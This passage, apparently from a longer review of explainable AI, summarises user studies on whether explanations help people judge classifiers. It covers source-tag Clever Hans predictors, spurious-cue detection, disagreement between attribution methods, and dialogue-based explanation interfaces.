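Book reviews were a partial exception. When the model was wrong, participants who saw highlights for its answer did 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could recognise these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that recognising them taught participants to rely on the model less.

They also tried highlighting the evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with uncertain advice, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the model helped only if they could also work out the right answer themselves. Highlights chosen by a person instead of LIME didn't significantly improve accuracy either, although more participants said the help was useful.

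### Finding a flaw nobody has pointed out

People have used explanations to find flaws that accuracy figures did not show. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues studied an older type of image classifier, trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It recognised horses well, but when they used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain some of its horse predictions, the heat maps were brightest in the lower left corner, on a small tag naming the photograph's source.

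About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the tag, the classifier's confidence that the image showed a horse fell sharply, and when they added one to a photograph of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and entrants of the competition that used the collection had overlooked the tags for years. Researchers call a model that relies on such an irrelevant feature a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its master.

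When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the output of a deep network they had trained on the same photographs hardly changed. But in *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020), a heat map from another deep network highlighted the tag. So even if one model doesn't rely on a flaw in the data, another may.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also missed a flaw when they looked through their deep network's heat maps for all 20 classes. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the photographs square, because the padding was usually plain blue in pictures of the sky. They found the flaw only after a program grouped the heat maps by similarity, which showed that the network had several distinct ways of recognising aeroplanes.

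Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether people could discover such flaws. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, judged dog-breed classifiers. Some of the classifiers relied on a cue the researchers had planted in the training images. The researchers warned only one of two groups of participants about possible cues.

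The explanations were SmoothGrad maps, influential training examples, or TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a prediction. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using the model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
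|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the participants who received both a warning and TCAV clearly rejected the flawed model. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered its rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt. Influential training examples did not help participants tell the flawed model from the sound one, with or without a warning.

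These results are compatible with the discovery of the source tag. A heat map can show that a model relies on a tag only if the image contains one. If a fifth of the horse photographs have a tag, someone who checks ten at random has an 89% chance of seeing one, but someone who checks three has a 49% chance. A tag is also a small, separate object that looks out of place when highlighted. In tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that saliency methods had much more trouble revealing reliance on a blurred background than on a tag. They also found that the maps often highlighted a tag that the model did not use, which is why Lapuschkin and colleagues needed to edit the images and run the classifier again.

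*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues after all, and proposes a score for comparing how well different types of explanation do this. But people don't always notice differences that a program can measure.

### When two methods disagree

Data scientists often use more than one explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with explanations at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of a refused loan that differed on whether a bankruptcy had counted towards the refusal or against it.

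Almost all interviewees thought attribution sizes from different methods were not comparable. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and with which signs. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common.

In the spam filter example, two methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the message with "free", "prize" and "click", gradient times input gives (2, 2, 1), so its top two words are "free" and "prize". Integrated gradients give (2, 0, 1) when the baseline message already contains "prize", so their top two are "free" and "click". The methods share one of their top two words, so the feature agreement at k = 2 is ½. They differ because gradient times input estimates the effect of removing each word, while integrated gradients explain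 the difference from a particular baseline.

Krishna and colleagues then showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree more. This would spare people the choice, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. For the refused loan, a more direct check would be to remove the bankruptcy from the application and run the model again.

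### Asking questions instead of rereading

Readers have to interpret a static explanation, including any such conflicts, on their own. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, compared a fixed report with a simple dialogue. They asked 200 people without specialist knowledge to predict a model's decisions about who earned more than $50,000.

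Both groups had access to the same material, which included LIME weights, anchors, the effects of changing one feature at a time, and suggestions from DiCE, a program that finds changes that would reverse a decision. One group received all of it at once in a written report. The other chose from a list of questions, such as which attributes mattered most, and saw the answers in a chat window.

The groups started at a similar level, but the dialogue group predicted the model's decisions better afterwards (p ≈ 0.004). They did not feel that they understood the model better, and they were not more confident. The participants who improved most tended to ask which features mattered most and then explore the effects of changing individual features.

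Mindlin and colleagues included only 107 of the 200 participants in their analysis. They excluded people who did not finish, failed attention checks or rushed. They also excluded those who justified their final answers with "work-life balance", an irrelevant feature added as a check. Some people in this last group may have been inattentive, but others may have misunderstood the explanations, and excluding them could distort the comparison.

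Zhang and colleagues compared talking to an expert with reading alone, and let participants in the conversation group ask any question. These participants believed they were chatting with an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies. To measure understanding, the researchers showed everyone heat maps from three image classifiers that gave identical answers, and asked which classifier would be most accurate on new images. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

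| Explanation and activity | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% |
| LIME, 15 minutes of reading | 37% | 40% |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% |
| Grad-CAM, 15 minutes of reading | 81% | 79% |

The conversations improved accuracy, but the choice of explanation method mattered more. People using Grad-CAM did far better before the conversations than people using LIME did after them. Many of the 397 questions participants asked were about basics, such as what a deep learning model is or how the explanation method works. Much of what the conversations added was therefore background knowledge that people need to understand a static heat map but can't get from it.

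*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, a review of 48 studies with users, reports that people found interactive explanations more useful and made better decisions with AI when using them, but took longer. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted.

A dialogue usually delivers the same explanations as a static display. *IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) describes an interactive program that lets users switch between LIME, SHAP, anchors and DiCE and choose how to display the results. The seven people who tried it liked it, but the researchers did not test whether it helped them understand the model better. Some systems also change their behaviour to match a user's edits to an explanation. *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium* describes one from a project funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The team added editing after static explanations had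 shown only limited benefits.

Talking about an explanation cannot make it more faithful if the explanation itself stays the same. Zhang and colleagues chose images for which the better classifiers had more sensible heat maps, because they wanted to test whether people understood the maps, not whether the maps were accurate. The conversations also raised participants' trust in the explanation method, from 4.15 to 4.92 on a seven-point scale for LIME and from 4.40 to 5.19 for Grad-CAM. If a map were misleading, such an increase in trust would make people more likely to accept a wrong account of the model.
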